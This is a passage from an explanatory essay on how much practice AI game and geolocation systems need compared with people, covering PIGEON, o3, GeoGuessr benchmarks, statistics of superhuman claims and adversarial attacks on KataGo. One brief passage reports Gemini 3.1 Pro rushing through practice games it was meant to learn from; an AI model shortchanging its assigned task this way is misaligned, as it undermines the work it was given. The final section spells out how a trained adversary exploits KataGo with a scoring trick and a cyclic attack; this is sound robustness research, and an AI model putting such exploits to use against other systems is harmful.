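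The two sides also disagree about how to count replay and imagination. Byrnes gives the hypothetical example of an AlphaZero that needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest of its 40 million or so games internally. He would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learned. People are usually not attending to anything new while they replay a memory, so mental practice takes the place of other experience.

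Counting repeats, BBF's 100,000 steps of play become 25.6 million presentations, at a replay ratio of 8 with 32 stored steps per update. Viewing them all at the speed of the game would take about 20 days without a break. BBF and the tester both had two hours of actual play, but no person could review two hours of play that many times in an afternoon.

Another participant suggested that people might also run many mental simulations, mostly unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible. Nobody knows how to count such simulations in a brain, so counting can't settle the question. Replay reduces the number of real attempts a program needs, which is what matters to someone training a robot. But leaving the imagined games out of a comparison of how brains and programs learn makes the program look closer to a person than it is.

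The remaining difference can be large, as it is in Go. A professional who starts at age 6, reaches full strength at 26, and averages three games a day would play about 22,000 games in that time. The total would be about 7,300 at one game a day and about 44,000 at six. By Wu's rough account, KataGo surpassed the best people after 1 million to 2.5 million games, or about 45 to 115 times the 22,000-game estimate.

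That ratio is uncertain in both directions. Professionals also solve problems, review their games with others and imagine many continuations they never play, so counting only their finished games understates their practice. They also inherit centuries of opening theory, while KataGo started from random play. If 100 million people have ever played Go, with an average of 1,000 games each, humanity has played 100 billion games. KataGo needed very few by comparison, although most human games were between amateurs and added nothing to what professionals know.

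### Learning an unfamiliar game today

Large language models gain broad knowledge from pretraining, so researchers can now test whether a system that starts with knowledge of keys, maps and rules can learn a new game as people do.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that finishes a game after long trial and error gets little credit.

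Scores on this test have risen quickly. The best model at release scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July, and in September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different developers. The higher one comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the record of earlier events it can consult. The same model therefore wasted far fewer actions learning these games when it had better access to its own experience. Neither score measures how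 much the developers had prepared the model for this type of game.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a longer test, EBR-bench, which uses Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times in a row; people take two to four hours to play it once. The models received the rulebook, a list of the cards and the map, and could take notes between games. The researchers told them to maximise their score in the last 20% of the games, which left the first 80% for learning.

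GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games, and all stayed far below the expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. Epoch AI guesses that new human players would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives in their first game, and that the models started out better than many of them would. Newer models scored somewhat higher than the previous year's, but only because they started higher.

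GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 repeatedly made a basic tactical mistake, pursuing objectives before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. As a result, both models lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and can play about 15 rounds in a day, while a player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about 5 rounds.

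The models also experimented too little. Players choose their cards before each game, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Counting only the main choices, there are 32 types of deck (4 × 4 × 2), yet every model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

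The evidence has limits. The expert score comes from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game, and Epoch AI hasn't yet measured a learning curve for people. The models mostly used simple software, although other tools made no clear difference in a few informal trials. The July results don't cover the newer models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives compared with the ten-game version of the test, and the researchers later reported a larger gain from a guide with more specific step-by-step instructions. The models could use some of a person's written lessons, but they had not worked out equally useful ones from their own games.

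## Geolocation: finding where a photograph was taken

Geolocation is the task of working out where a photograph was taken from the image alone, using clues such as signs, road markings, plants, soil and the side of the road on which people drive. A Go program can generate new training games whenever it needs them, but a geolocation system needs photographs of real places, which someone has to visit. These photographs are easy to label with their locations because phones and camera cars usually record the coordinates along with the image.

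GeoGuessr, an online game released in 2013, turned this into a competitive sport. It shows the player a panorama from Google Street View, and the player marks a guess on a map. In many versions of the game, players can also move along the road to look for clues. On the world map, the score is approximately

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 100 km away scores about 4,680 points, one 1,000 km away about 2,560, and one 5,000 km away only 175. An average score therefore depends mostly on how often a player makes a very large mistake. Improving a guess from 50 km to 10 km adds only about 130 points.

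### Dividing the Earth into cells

Predicting latitude and longitude directly works badly when a picture is ambiguous. Suppose a street looks equally likely to be in Madrid or Buenos Aires. A network that minimises its average squared error would predict a point halfway between them, in the Atlantic Ocean. If the network instead divides the Earth into cells and assigns each one a probability, it can give half the probability to each city and then choose one.

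Google's PlaNet (2016) introduced this approach with neural networks. It started from random parameters and trained on about 91 million web photographs with coordinates attached. Its developers divided the Earth into 26,263 cells, with smaller cells where photographs were more common. PlaNet won 28 of 50 rounds of GeoGuessr against ten people who were well travelled but weren't expert players. Its median error was about 1,130 km, compared with 2,320 km for the people.

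PlaNet's cells came from a geometric grid, so a boundary could cut through a town, and one cell could contain parts of two countries. Its training also treated all wrong cells alike. For a photograph from Vienna, it penalized probability assigned to a neighboring cell as much as probability assigned to a cell in Brazil.

### How PIGEON works

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford University program that addressed both problems. It started as a class project and went on to beat a professional GeoGuessr player. The group collected 100,000 random locations from the game and took four images at each, facing directions 90 degrees apart.

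PIGEON uses the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained on 400 million captioned images, so it didn't have to learn to recognize what images show from its own 400,000 images alone. An encoder converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP also has a text encoder, and training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. Captions on the web often name places, so CLIP had probably already learned some geography.

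The researchers continued this training with captions generated from each location's coordinates. They looked up the region, the climate zone and which side of the road people drive on, and put the answers into template sentences such as "This location has a temperate oceanic climate." They also took the month and the camera's direction from the image data. They included the month to keep the network from assuming that snow always indicates a place near the poles. Like KataGo's ownership predictions in Go, the captions give the network several things to learn from each example.

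The researchers created the cells by merging small neighbouring administrative districts until each cell contained enough training locations. They never merged districts across a national border, because road signs and markings often change there. If a district contained too many locations, as in a large city, they split it around natural clusters. This produced 2,203 cells, with an average of about 45 training locations each.

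PIGEON then learned to choose among the cells using labels that depend on distance:

label = exp(−extra distance / τ)

The extra distance is how much farther the photograph is from a given cell's centre than from the centre of the correct cell. The constant τ is 75 km. Suppose the centre of the correct cell is 30 km from the photograph.

| Distance to the cell's centre | Extra distance | Label | Best probability |
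|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km (correct cell) | 0 km | 1 | 66% |
| 105 km | 75 km | 0.37 | 24% |
| 180 km | 150 km | 0.14 | 9% |
| 330 km | 300 km | 0.02 | 1% |

The loss is −Σ label × log p, where p is the network's probability for each cell. If these four were the only cells, the loss would be lowest when p matched the last column, which is each label divided by the sum of the labels. The network therefore learns that the neighbouring cells are nearly right, much as a chess network trained on action-values learns how close the other moves came to the best one. An ordinary label would put all the weight on the correct cell.

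A cell can still be hundreds of kilometres wide, so PIGEON looks for similar places within the five most probable cells. It compares the new embedding with those of the training locations, which it has grouped into clusters within each cell. This comparison can change the choice of cell. If two cells have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but their best matches have similarity scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the products are 0.15 and 0.20, so PIGEON chooses the second cell. It then answers with the coordinates of the most similar training location, so it has at most 100,000 possible answers.

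### What each part contributed

Haas and colleagues tested the program on 5,000 locations kept out of training. They removed components one after another, and the table lists the results from the simplest version to the complete program.

| Component added | Correct country | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with simple cells, one image | 72.1% | 148.0 km | 1.3% |
| Distance-based labels | 74.7% | 131.1 km | 0.9% |
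| Four images instead of one | 87.6% | 60.8 km | 1.1% |
| Training CLIP's last layer | 87.9% | 61.8 km | 1.1% |
| Predicting climate, season and other facts | 88.0% | 60.6 km | 1.2% |
| Cells that follow borders | 89.4% | 55.5 km | 1.2% |
| Training with generated captions | 91.1% | 50.0 km | 1.3% |
| Search for similar places | 91.8% | 45.5 km | 4.8% |
| Freezing CLIP's last layer again | 92.0% | 44.4 km | 5.4% |

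The largest improvement came from showing the program four images of each place instead of one, which cut the median error from 131 km to 61 km. A sign or a distinctive pole may be visible in only one direction, and training can't recover a clue that isn't in the picture. In the most densely populated fifth of the locations, the complete program's median error was below 10 km. Its predictions were least certain for tunnels, forests and open water.

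The size of each step depends on the order in which the researchers removed the components. In this table, the generated captions reduce the median error by 5.5 km. But when the researchers removed only the captions from the complete program, the error rose by 13.4 km, from 44.4 to 57.8, perhaps because the search for similar places also relies on the embeddings that the captions improve.

### PIGEON against people

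The researchers connected PIGEON to GeoGuessr and had it play 458 matches against people in a blind experiment. Its typical error was smaller than that of players in the Champion Division, which the paper describes as the top 0.01%. PIGEON had only its four images, while its opponents could move along the road and had at least 15 seconds to do so after PIGEON guessed. About 1.8% of the locations in these games were within 100 metres of one in PIGEON's training data, too few to explain the result.

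PIGEON also won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals. These results show that it played at an expert level, but they don't establish that it was better than every human player. Six games against one person are limited evidence that it could reliably beat the best players, and the top 0.01% would include 6,500 people if the figure refers to all of GeoGuessr's 65 million players in 2023.

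### Few labels and a large pretrained network

For its final task, PIGEON used 400,000 labelled images from 100,000 locations, about 1/230 as many as PlaNet's 91 million photographs. But PIGEON also relied on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and its training with generated captions used about a million Street View samples. PIGEON therefore learned from more images in total than PlaNet, although its developers had to collect far fewer.

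The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining, because PIGEON had other advantages. It had four views of each place, better cells and better labels. It also trained on the same kind of image used in the test, while PlaNet trained on whatever images people had uploaded to the web.

Haas and colleagues also built PIGEOTTO, a version for ordinary photographs. It used almost the same method but received only one image per location. It was trained on 4,166,186 photographs from Flickr and 340,579 pictures of landmarks from Wikipedia, with no Street View images.

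PIGEOTTO's hardest test was GWS15k, a collection of Street View images. In GWS15k, 92% of the locations were more than 100 metres from any photograph in the Flickr collection, compared with 23% to 42% in the other four tests. PIGEOTTO's median error on GWS15k was 415 km, and it placed 66% of the images within 750 km. The best earlier program, GeoDecoder, had a median error of about 2,500 km and placed 27% within 750 km.

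GeoDecoder had trained on the same Flickr collection. When the researchers left out the landmarks to match GeoDecoder's training data, PIGEOTTO's median error was still only 441 km, so most of the improvement came from the method and CLIP rather than extra photographs with coordinates.

PIGEOTTO used 11 times as many labelled images as PIGEON, but its error on unfamiliar Street View locations was about nine times as large. The exact ratio is unreliable because the tests used different locations. Part of the difference comes from PIGEOTTO having one view instead of four, but a version of PIGEON with one view, simpler cells and none of the later improvements still had a median error of only 131 km. A smaller collection of Street View images was probably more useful for this task than a larger one of holiday photographs, many of which show people, food or the inside of a room.

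### OpenAI's o3 and its critics

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a general language model that can reason about images. People soon noticed that it was good at geolocation. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a picture of a kite over a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in California. Sceptics suspected that o3 had read hidden location data in the image file, remembered where she lived or traced her internet connection.

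The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* tested these explanations with five pictures. One came from Street View, and the others were old personal photographs that had never been online. The blogger re-saved screenshots of them to remove the metadata and flipped them horizontally to make them harder to match with images on the web.

| Picture | o3's answer |
|---|---|
| Featureless plain on the Texas–New Mexico border | correct region, about 180 km away |
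| Rocks on a mountainside in Nepal | correct, to within about 8 km |
| College dormitory room in California | Ohio |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Patch of brown water from the Mekong in Thailand | the Ganges, with the Mekong as its fourth guess |

The first two answers are hard to explain by hidden data or an internet address. The failures also suggest that o3 did not read coordinates from the files, because it would then have located the lawn as easily as the mountain. When the blogger added a full view of the lawn's house, o3 placed it in Minnesota. Five pictures are too few to estimate the model's accuracy, and the blogger chose them to be unusually difficult.

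Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the Champion Division, played a five-round match against o3. Willison (2025) reported in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 won narrowly on total points, although Patterson's guess was closer in three rounds. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 identified all five countries and came within a few hundred metres twice. Patterson also put false coordinates into the image files. When he reminded the model to read them, it rejected them because they pointed to Bangkok and the photograph showed the Andes.

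Critics pointed out that o3 could search the web, which GeoGuessr players normally can't do. Patterson replied that o3 had searched in two of the five rounds and that the search had mattered in only one. In such a close match, one round could have changed the winner. Astral Codex Ten also doubted that the match was a good test of skill, because about half of the pictures contained readable place names. When most guesses are nearly right, small differences in where players click can decide the result. A few other people who tried the same pictures beat o3's score. One reader quoted in the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* thought none of the results matched those of top players.

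Some of the excitement was about a prompt of more than a thousand words that Piper wrote to guide the model's reasoning. *The famous O3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, a later blog post, compared it with a plain prompt on 200 photographs from public collections. The median error was 83 km with the plain prompt and 102 km with Piper's. The plain prompt's mean error was 441 km, much larger than its median, because some guesses were very far away. The photographs came from sites that often publish the location next to the picture, so o3 may have seen some in training.

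### General models against champions

Later benchmarks compared general models with stronger players. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three experts, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, to identify locations and explain how they did it.

| Player or model | Correct country |
|---|---|
| Radu Casapu | 97.3% |
| Second expert | 96.7% |
| Third expert | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% |
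| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% |

Casapu was wrong about once in 38 locations and Gemini 2.5 Pro about once in 11, although Gemini did slightly better than the third expert. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. The experts' percentages correspond to whole numbers out of the 150 locations they shared, and the models' to whole numbers out of all 500, so the experts and models probably weren't judged on exactly the same pictures. The difference between Casapu and Gemini is probably too large for different pictures to explain.

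Talreja and colleagues concluded that people were still slightly better, and they questioned PIGEON's claim to have outperformed the best players. But they didn't test PIGEON itself. Haas and colleagues had withheld its parameters because accurate geolocation can threaten people's privacy.

The explanations differed more than the guesses did. Talreja and colleagues scored how well each explanation agreed with an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experts averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Yet GPT-4.1 was the least accurate of the five commercial models at naming the country. Models often named a country first and then listed supporting evidence, including details that weren't in the picture. A model's account of how it found a beach from the colour of the sand may therefore be a poor guide to how it did so.

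*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. The 23 models it tested could turn, zoom and move through stored panoramas, with 40 steps each. They had no internet access, so the objection about web search does not apply. In the table, the finalists' score uses the better of the two players' guesses in each round, and the other rows give the average scores of four of the models.

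| | Standard test | 80 steps | No movement | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists, better guess | 4,770 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,594 | 4,646 | 4,551 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,407 | 4,100 | 2,388 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,016 | 3,038 | 2,668 | 3,999 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 2,744 | 3,939 | 0 |

In the standard test, the best model's score corresponded to an error of 207 km, compared with 70 km for the finalists. When Opus 4.8 couldn't move, its score corresponded to an error of about 110 km. This was its best result among the several conditions tested, but with only 42 rounds, the differences between conditions could be partly luck.

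The comparison is unequal in other ways. The finalists had one minute per round and a map to place their guesses on, while the models had more time but had to write down coordinates from memory. Using the better of the two finalists' guesses also sets a higher standard than either finalist met alone. On this evidence, Opus 4.8 is close to the finalists but not above them. The benchmark didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, the newer models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

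Many low scores came from failing to answer rather than from poor geography. Across all the models, 46% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. On a second set of 80 locations, Grok 4.3 averaged 1,547 points overall but 4,419 on those it answered. Most models did better when they couldn't move, because they stopped wasting steps on moving. Web search helped Kimi K2.5 commit to an answer, but Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and scored zero in every round. *Where on Earth?* (2025) similarly found that web search didn't reliably improve geolocation across 13 earlier models.

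The championship rounds were televised, so the models might have learned the answers from the broadcasts. Mao and colleagues checked this with the second set, which had never been used in a public competition. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and 19 of the 23 scored higher on the second, so memorising the broadcasts probably doesn't explain the results.

Being good at locating a panorama also didn't mean a model was good at exploring one. In another part of the benchmark, models had to find, read or count objects that weren't visible from the starting point, and none answered more than 35% correctly. GPT-5.4 ranked third on the 80 new locations but tied for 18th at finding objects.

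### Training a small model on 1,000 locations

None of these tests shows how much practice at GeoGuessr a general model needs, because nobody outside the companies knows how much it has already had. Hugging Face's *How to turn a game into an RL environment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the amount of additional data is known exactly. The developers built their own version of the game and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on it.

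They took the images from Mapillary, a collection of street photographs from volunteers, because Google's terms prohibit storing Street View images in bulk for training. They prepared 3,452 training locations and 200 test locations. Neighbouring images on Mapillary can be only 3 metres apart, so they kept every test location at least 1 km from the training locations and took no test images from recorded drives used for training.

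The model made eight attempts at each location. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

This comparison only works if the rewards differ. The developers' first reward was GeoGuessr's own score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, minus a small penalty for each action. When they applied it to 200 recorded games, 77 received exactly zero. A miss of 3,324 km received the same reward as one of 18,723 km, so the model could not learn from the difference. They added a second term that falls more slowly with distance and made the penalty a percentage of the reward. With the new term, the rewards for those two misses were about 0.31 and 0.01 before subtracting the penalty.

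The best run went through 1,000 of the training locations once, with eight attempts at each, for a total of 8,000. It took ten hours on four GPUs and cost about $100. The model's median error on the test locations fell from 1,226 km to 662 km, and the share of countries it named correctly rose from 21% to 33%. The small model then outscored GPT-5.4 mini and a Qwen model about a hundred times its size, but not Claude Sonnet 5, whose median error was 324 km. No people took the test, but naming the correct country 33% of the time is far from expert level.

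Nearly all the improvement came from the first 200 locations, or 1,600 attempts. By then the median error was 675 km. So few examples can't have taught the model much about what the world looks like. Its behaviour suggests that it learned a guessing strategy instead. At first it used almost seven turns per location, looking around and placing trial pins on the map. By the end it used about one turn and named a major city in the region that the first view suggested. For scenes in Italy, it repeatedly gave the coordinates of Rome.

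The developers suspected that the model was cheating, but they found no leaked answers and no sign of memorised locations. They concluded that long reasoning had been making this small model worse, often by leading it to the wrong continent. Training taught it to rely on its first impression, which came from pretraining. The change in behaviour may be somewhat exaggerated, because the model could see all its earlier images during training but only the current one during the test.

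Other runs on the same data were much less successful. The gains in the table are on the developers' scale from 0 to 1, where the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored about 0.48.

| Run | Locations per update | Division by standard deviation | Pull towards the original model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 billion parameters | 1 | yes | no | 0.162 |
| 2, 4 billion parameters | 2 | no | yes | 0.033 |
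| 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 | no | yes | 0.066 |
| 3, 4 billion parameters | 2 | yes | no | 0.072 |

The developers changed the settings for the second run because the first had looked unstable. As the model became more certain, its eight attempts at a location became more alike, and the standard deviation of their rewards shrank. Training divided differences in reward by this standard deviation, so a value of 0.016, which was typical of the first run, multiplied them by about 60. The second run used two locations in each update, so the standard deviation also included the difference between an easy location and a hard one. It stayed near 0.19, and the multiplier was only about 5. The second run was stable but learned much less.

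The developers think the large multipliers produced most of the improvement. But the first run also penalized each action five times as heavily, which may have encouraged the model to answer immediately. No run changed only one of these settings, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Two more runs crashed, one because the server accepted only four games at a time and the other because it ran out of memory after 29 updates. A trial before training had also uncovered a mistake that would have ruined any run. The game's instructions gave the model 24 turns, but the training program stopped it after 12. In six attempts the model never reached an answer, so the reward was always zero. The reward alone would have made the task look impossible for the model to learn from any amount of data.

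### What the general models had already seen

The companies behind o3, Claude and Gemini don't say how many photographs with known locations their models have trained on. Participants in the discussion of *What's up with AI's vision* (Bartosik, 2025) suggested several possible sources. Captions on the web often say where a picture was taken, so recognising the place helps a model predict them. The training data might also include the coordinates stored in image files. Or the developers might have trained the models on geolocation directly, as Hugging Face did with Qwen. One participant gave a 25% chance that o3 had trained on exactly the GeoGuessr task, and a 40% chance that it had learned from captions.

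Some informal evidence supports the caption explanation. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, also tended to name a location when the prompt was "This picture was taken", a phrase that often comes before a place or date. But this doesn't rule out direct training in newer models, and it doesn't show how many captions were involved.

Tests on private photographs, like the Astral Codex Ten one, show that a model can do more than recall a particular image, but they don't show how many other pictures of the same mountain or city it has seen. The models in *Where on Earth?* scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. This could reflect uneven training data, although some regions may be harder to recognise.

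The 1,000 locations in Hugging Face's experiment were therefore only the data needed to improve a model that had already learned a great deal. Nobody outside the companies can say whether Claude Opus 4.8 was trained on more photographs with known locations than PlaNet's 91 million.

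## How a claim of superhuman play is tested

Testing a claim of superhuman play means choosing an opponent, the number of games and the conditions, and deciding whether the opponent may study the program first. PIGEON, the Stanford geolocation program, won all six of its games against a leading GeoGuessr professional. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often a weaker program would also have won all six.

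### Winning streaks

If a program wins each game with probability w, and the games are independent, it wins six in a row with probability w⁶. A program with a true win rate of 90% would do so 53% of the time, and one exactly as strong as its opponent would do so 1.6% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the win rate at which a streak this long would have a probability of only 5%. For n wins in n games, it is

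lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For PIGEON this gives 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%. The table applies the same formula to other unbeaten records. Human.exe is a rule-based program for Generals.io.

| Record | Lower bound on the win rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against Team OG, 2–0 | 22% |
| PIGEON against a professional, 6–0 | 61% |
| Generals.io agent against Human.exe, 13–0 | 79% |
| ELF OpenGo against four leading Go professionals, 20–0 | 86% |
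| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee, 100–0 | 97% |

PIGEON was therefore very probably better than this professional, but it might still have lost almost four in ten games in a longer match. It would have needed 29 straight wins to raise the lower bound on its win rate to 90%. More games against the same person wouldn't establish how it would do against other top players, who may have different strengths.

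### Twenty games against one champion

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The usual test leaves out the draws and asks how often a player would win at least 15 of 16 games if each result were a coin toss. There are 2^16, or 65,536, possible sequences of results. One of them contains 16 wins and 16 contain a single loss, so the probability is

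p = (16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

This calculation assumes that the games were independent, and Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that they were not. They told Niemeijer that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, and spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. If he had found a reliable trick in the fifth game, he could have used it in every later game. Players can also lose confidence after a few defeats and play worse. The true probability of such a score could therefore be higher or lower than 0.00026.

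The researchers chose this arrangement because they wanted Niemeijer to look for weaknesses. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought that playing so many games without adapting was a large handicap for Ataraxos. The program also used less time, averaging about 1.26 seconds per move. A 15–1 score under these conditions is strong evidence that it was better than Niemeijer, even without an exact p-value. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship, which makes it less likely that its style happened to suit one opponent.

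When the score is closer, it takes many more games to show that one player is stronger. In the first of its two series against the top-ranked player of Barrage Stratego, the program won 26 games and lost 21. If the two were equally strong, the program would do at least that well about 28% of the time. Over all four Barrage series, it won 122 games and lost 64. Sokota and colleagues give a p-value below 0.000013 for that record, with the same warning about independence.

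### Two months on a public ladder

Straka and colleagues tested their Generals.io agent on the game's public ladder, against opponents the site assigned. Over two months, it won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). Many of those opponents were far from the best, so the overall win rate alone can't show that the agent is superhuman. Against people in the highest rating group, it won 110 of 158 games (about 70%).

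The researchers also recalculated the ratings of all 14,616 players from the 173,776 ranked games of that period. In the Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game by

K × (result − expected score)

In Elo ratings, the constant K sets how much one game can change a player's rating. A win against an equal opponent adds 20 points if K is 40 and 5 if K is 10. With a large K, ratings depend heavily on the last few games, so among thousands of players, someone may have a high rating after a lucky streak. The agent came first at every value of K tested, but its lead was more secure at some values than at others.

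| K | Agent's lead in Elo points | Chance that another player was rated at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | 156 | 25% |

The 25% mostly reflects how unstable ratings are when K is 40. Long series avoid this problem because they compare two players directly. The agent's 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, gives a lower bound of 68% on its win rate. Its 32–18 record against shimatetsu gives a lower bound of only 51%, and a player only as strong as shimatetsu would do that well about 3% of the time.

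The agent's ten weekly first places are weaker evidence than they seem, because each week's ratings carry over from the week before. Researchers also have little control over how hard people on a ladder try or how well they prepare. But the agent's parameters stayed the same throughout, its games were public, and Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness. Together with the ladder results, these conditions provide stronger evidence than six games against one professional.

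### Reaction time and restricted rules

Generals.io lets each player move once every half second, so a program can't win by issuing hundreds of extra commands. StarCraft II has no such limit, and players control many units at once. In December 2018, an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. All ten games used the same map and only one of the game's three races, and TLO normally played a different race.

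DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Critics replied that an average was the wrong measure, because people make many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar could briefly exceed 1,000 precise actions per minute in a battle, when speed mattered most. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera. In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move the camera too. But this was a single game, and that version had trained for less time, so the result doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

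For its later tests, DeepMind kept the camera restriction and allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the public ladder and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked players. This test was fairer than the first matches, but it supports a claim of expert rather than superhuman play, because the best professionals were among the remaining 0.2%.

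OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from more than a hundred heroes with different abilities, but the program's final matches allowed only 17 and excluded some items that let a player control several units. The program received the state of the game as numbers instead of screen images, and reacted in about a fifth of a second. It lost both its games against professional teams at a major tournament in August 2018, eight months before its win over Team OG.

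Soon after that win, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for several days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Most of its opponents were much weaker than OG, so this record is weak evidence of how it compared with the best teams. Its 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once and may have found strategies it handled badly. Straka and colleagues describe OpenAI Five as superhuman at Dota 2, but it was tested only on the restricted game, and two wins against one champion team are a small sample.

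### Training an adversary to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, the self-play Go program, by training another program solely to beat it. None of the tests described above included such a search.

The adversary started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it run that network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program could, but did not let it read the network's parameters.

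The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played weak versions from early in KataGo's training and moved on to stronger ones when it won often enough. It then played versions that searched more before each move.

The first successful adversary used a scoring technicality. It took a small corner and scattered stones in KataGo's much larger territory. Human players would normally agree that these stones were lost, but under the computer rules KataGo was using, the territory did not count until KataGo captured them. KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

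This result reveals little about KataGo's understanding of Go. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the remaining empty points until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

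Using this cyclic attack, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to play much better than any person. In sets of 50 games, the adversary won 82% when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and 72% when it ran 10 million, which would take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The adversary ran only 600 simulations per move, and running more didn't help.

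Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training had taken. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, but it doesn't win by playing Go well, and amateurs can beat it easily. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle like this, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

### People can copy the attack

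A person can also carry out the attack, which makes it more relevant to a comparison with human players. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer during play. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

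Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such strong programs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when the program used 100,000 simulations per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

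Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their work. So a program can face strong opponents for years before anyone finds a fairly simple way to beat it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary was losing nearly every game against the new networks, even when the networks searched very little. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against these networks, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

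In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest and tested two other defences. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and those in *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the later work.

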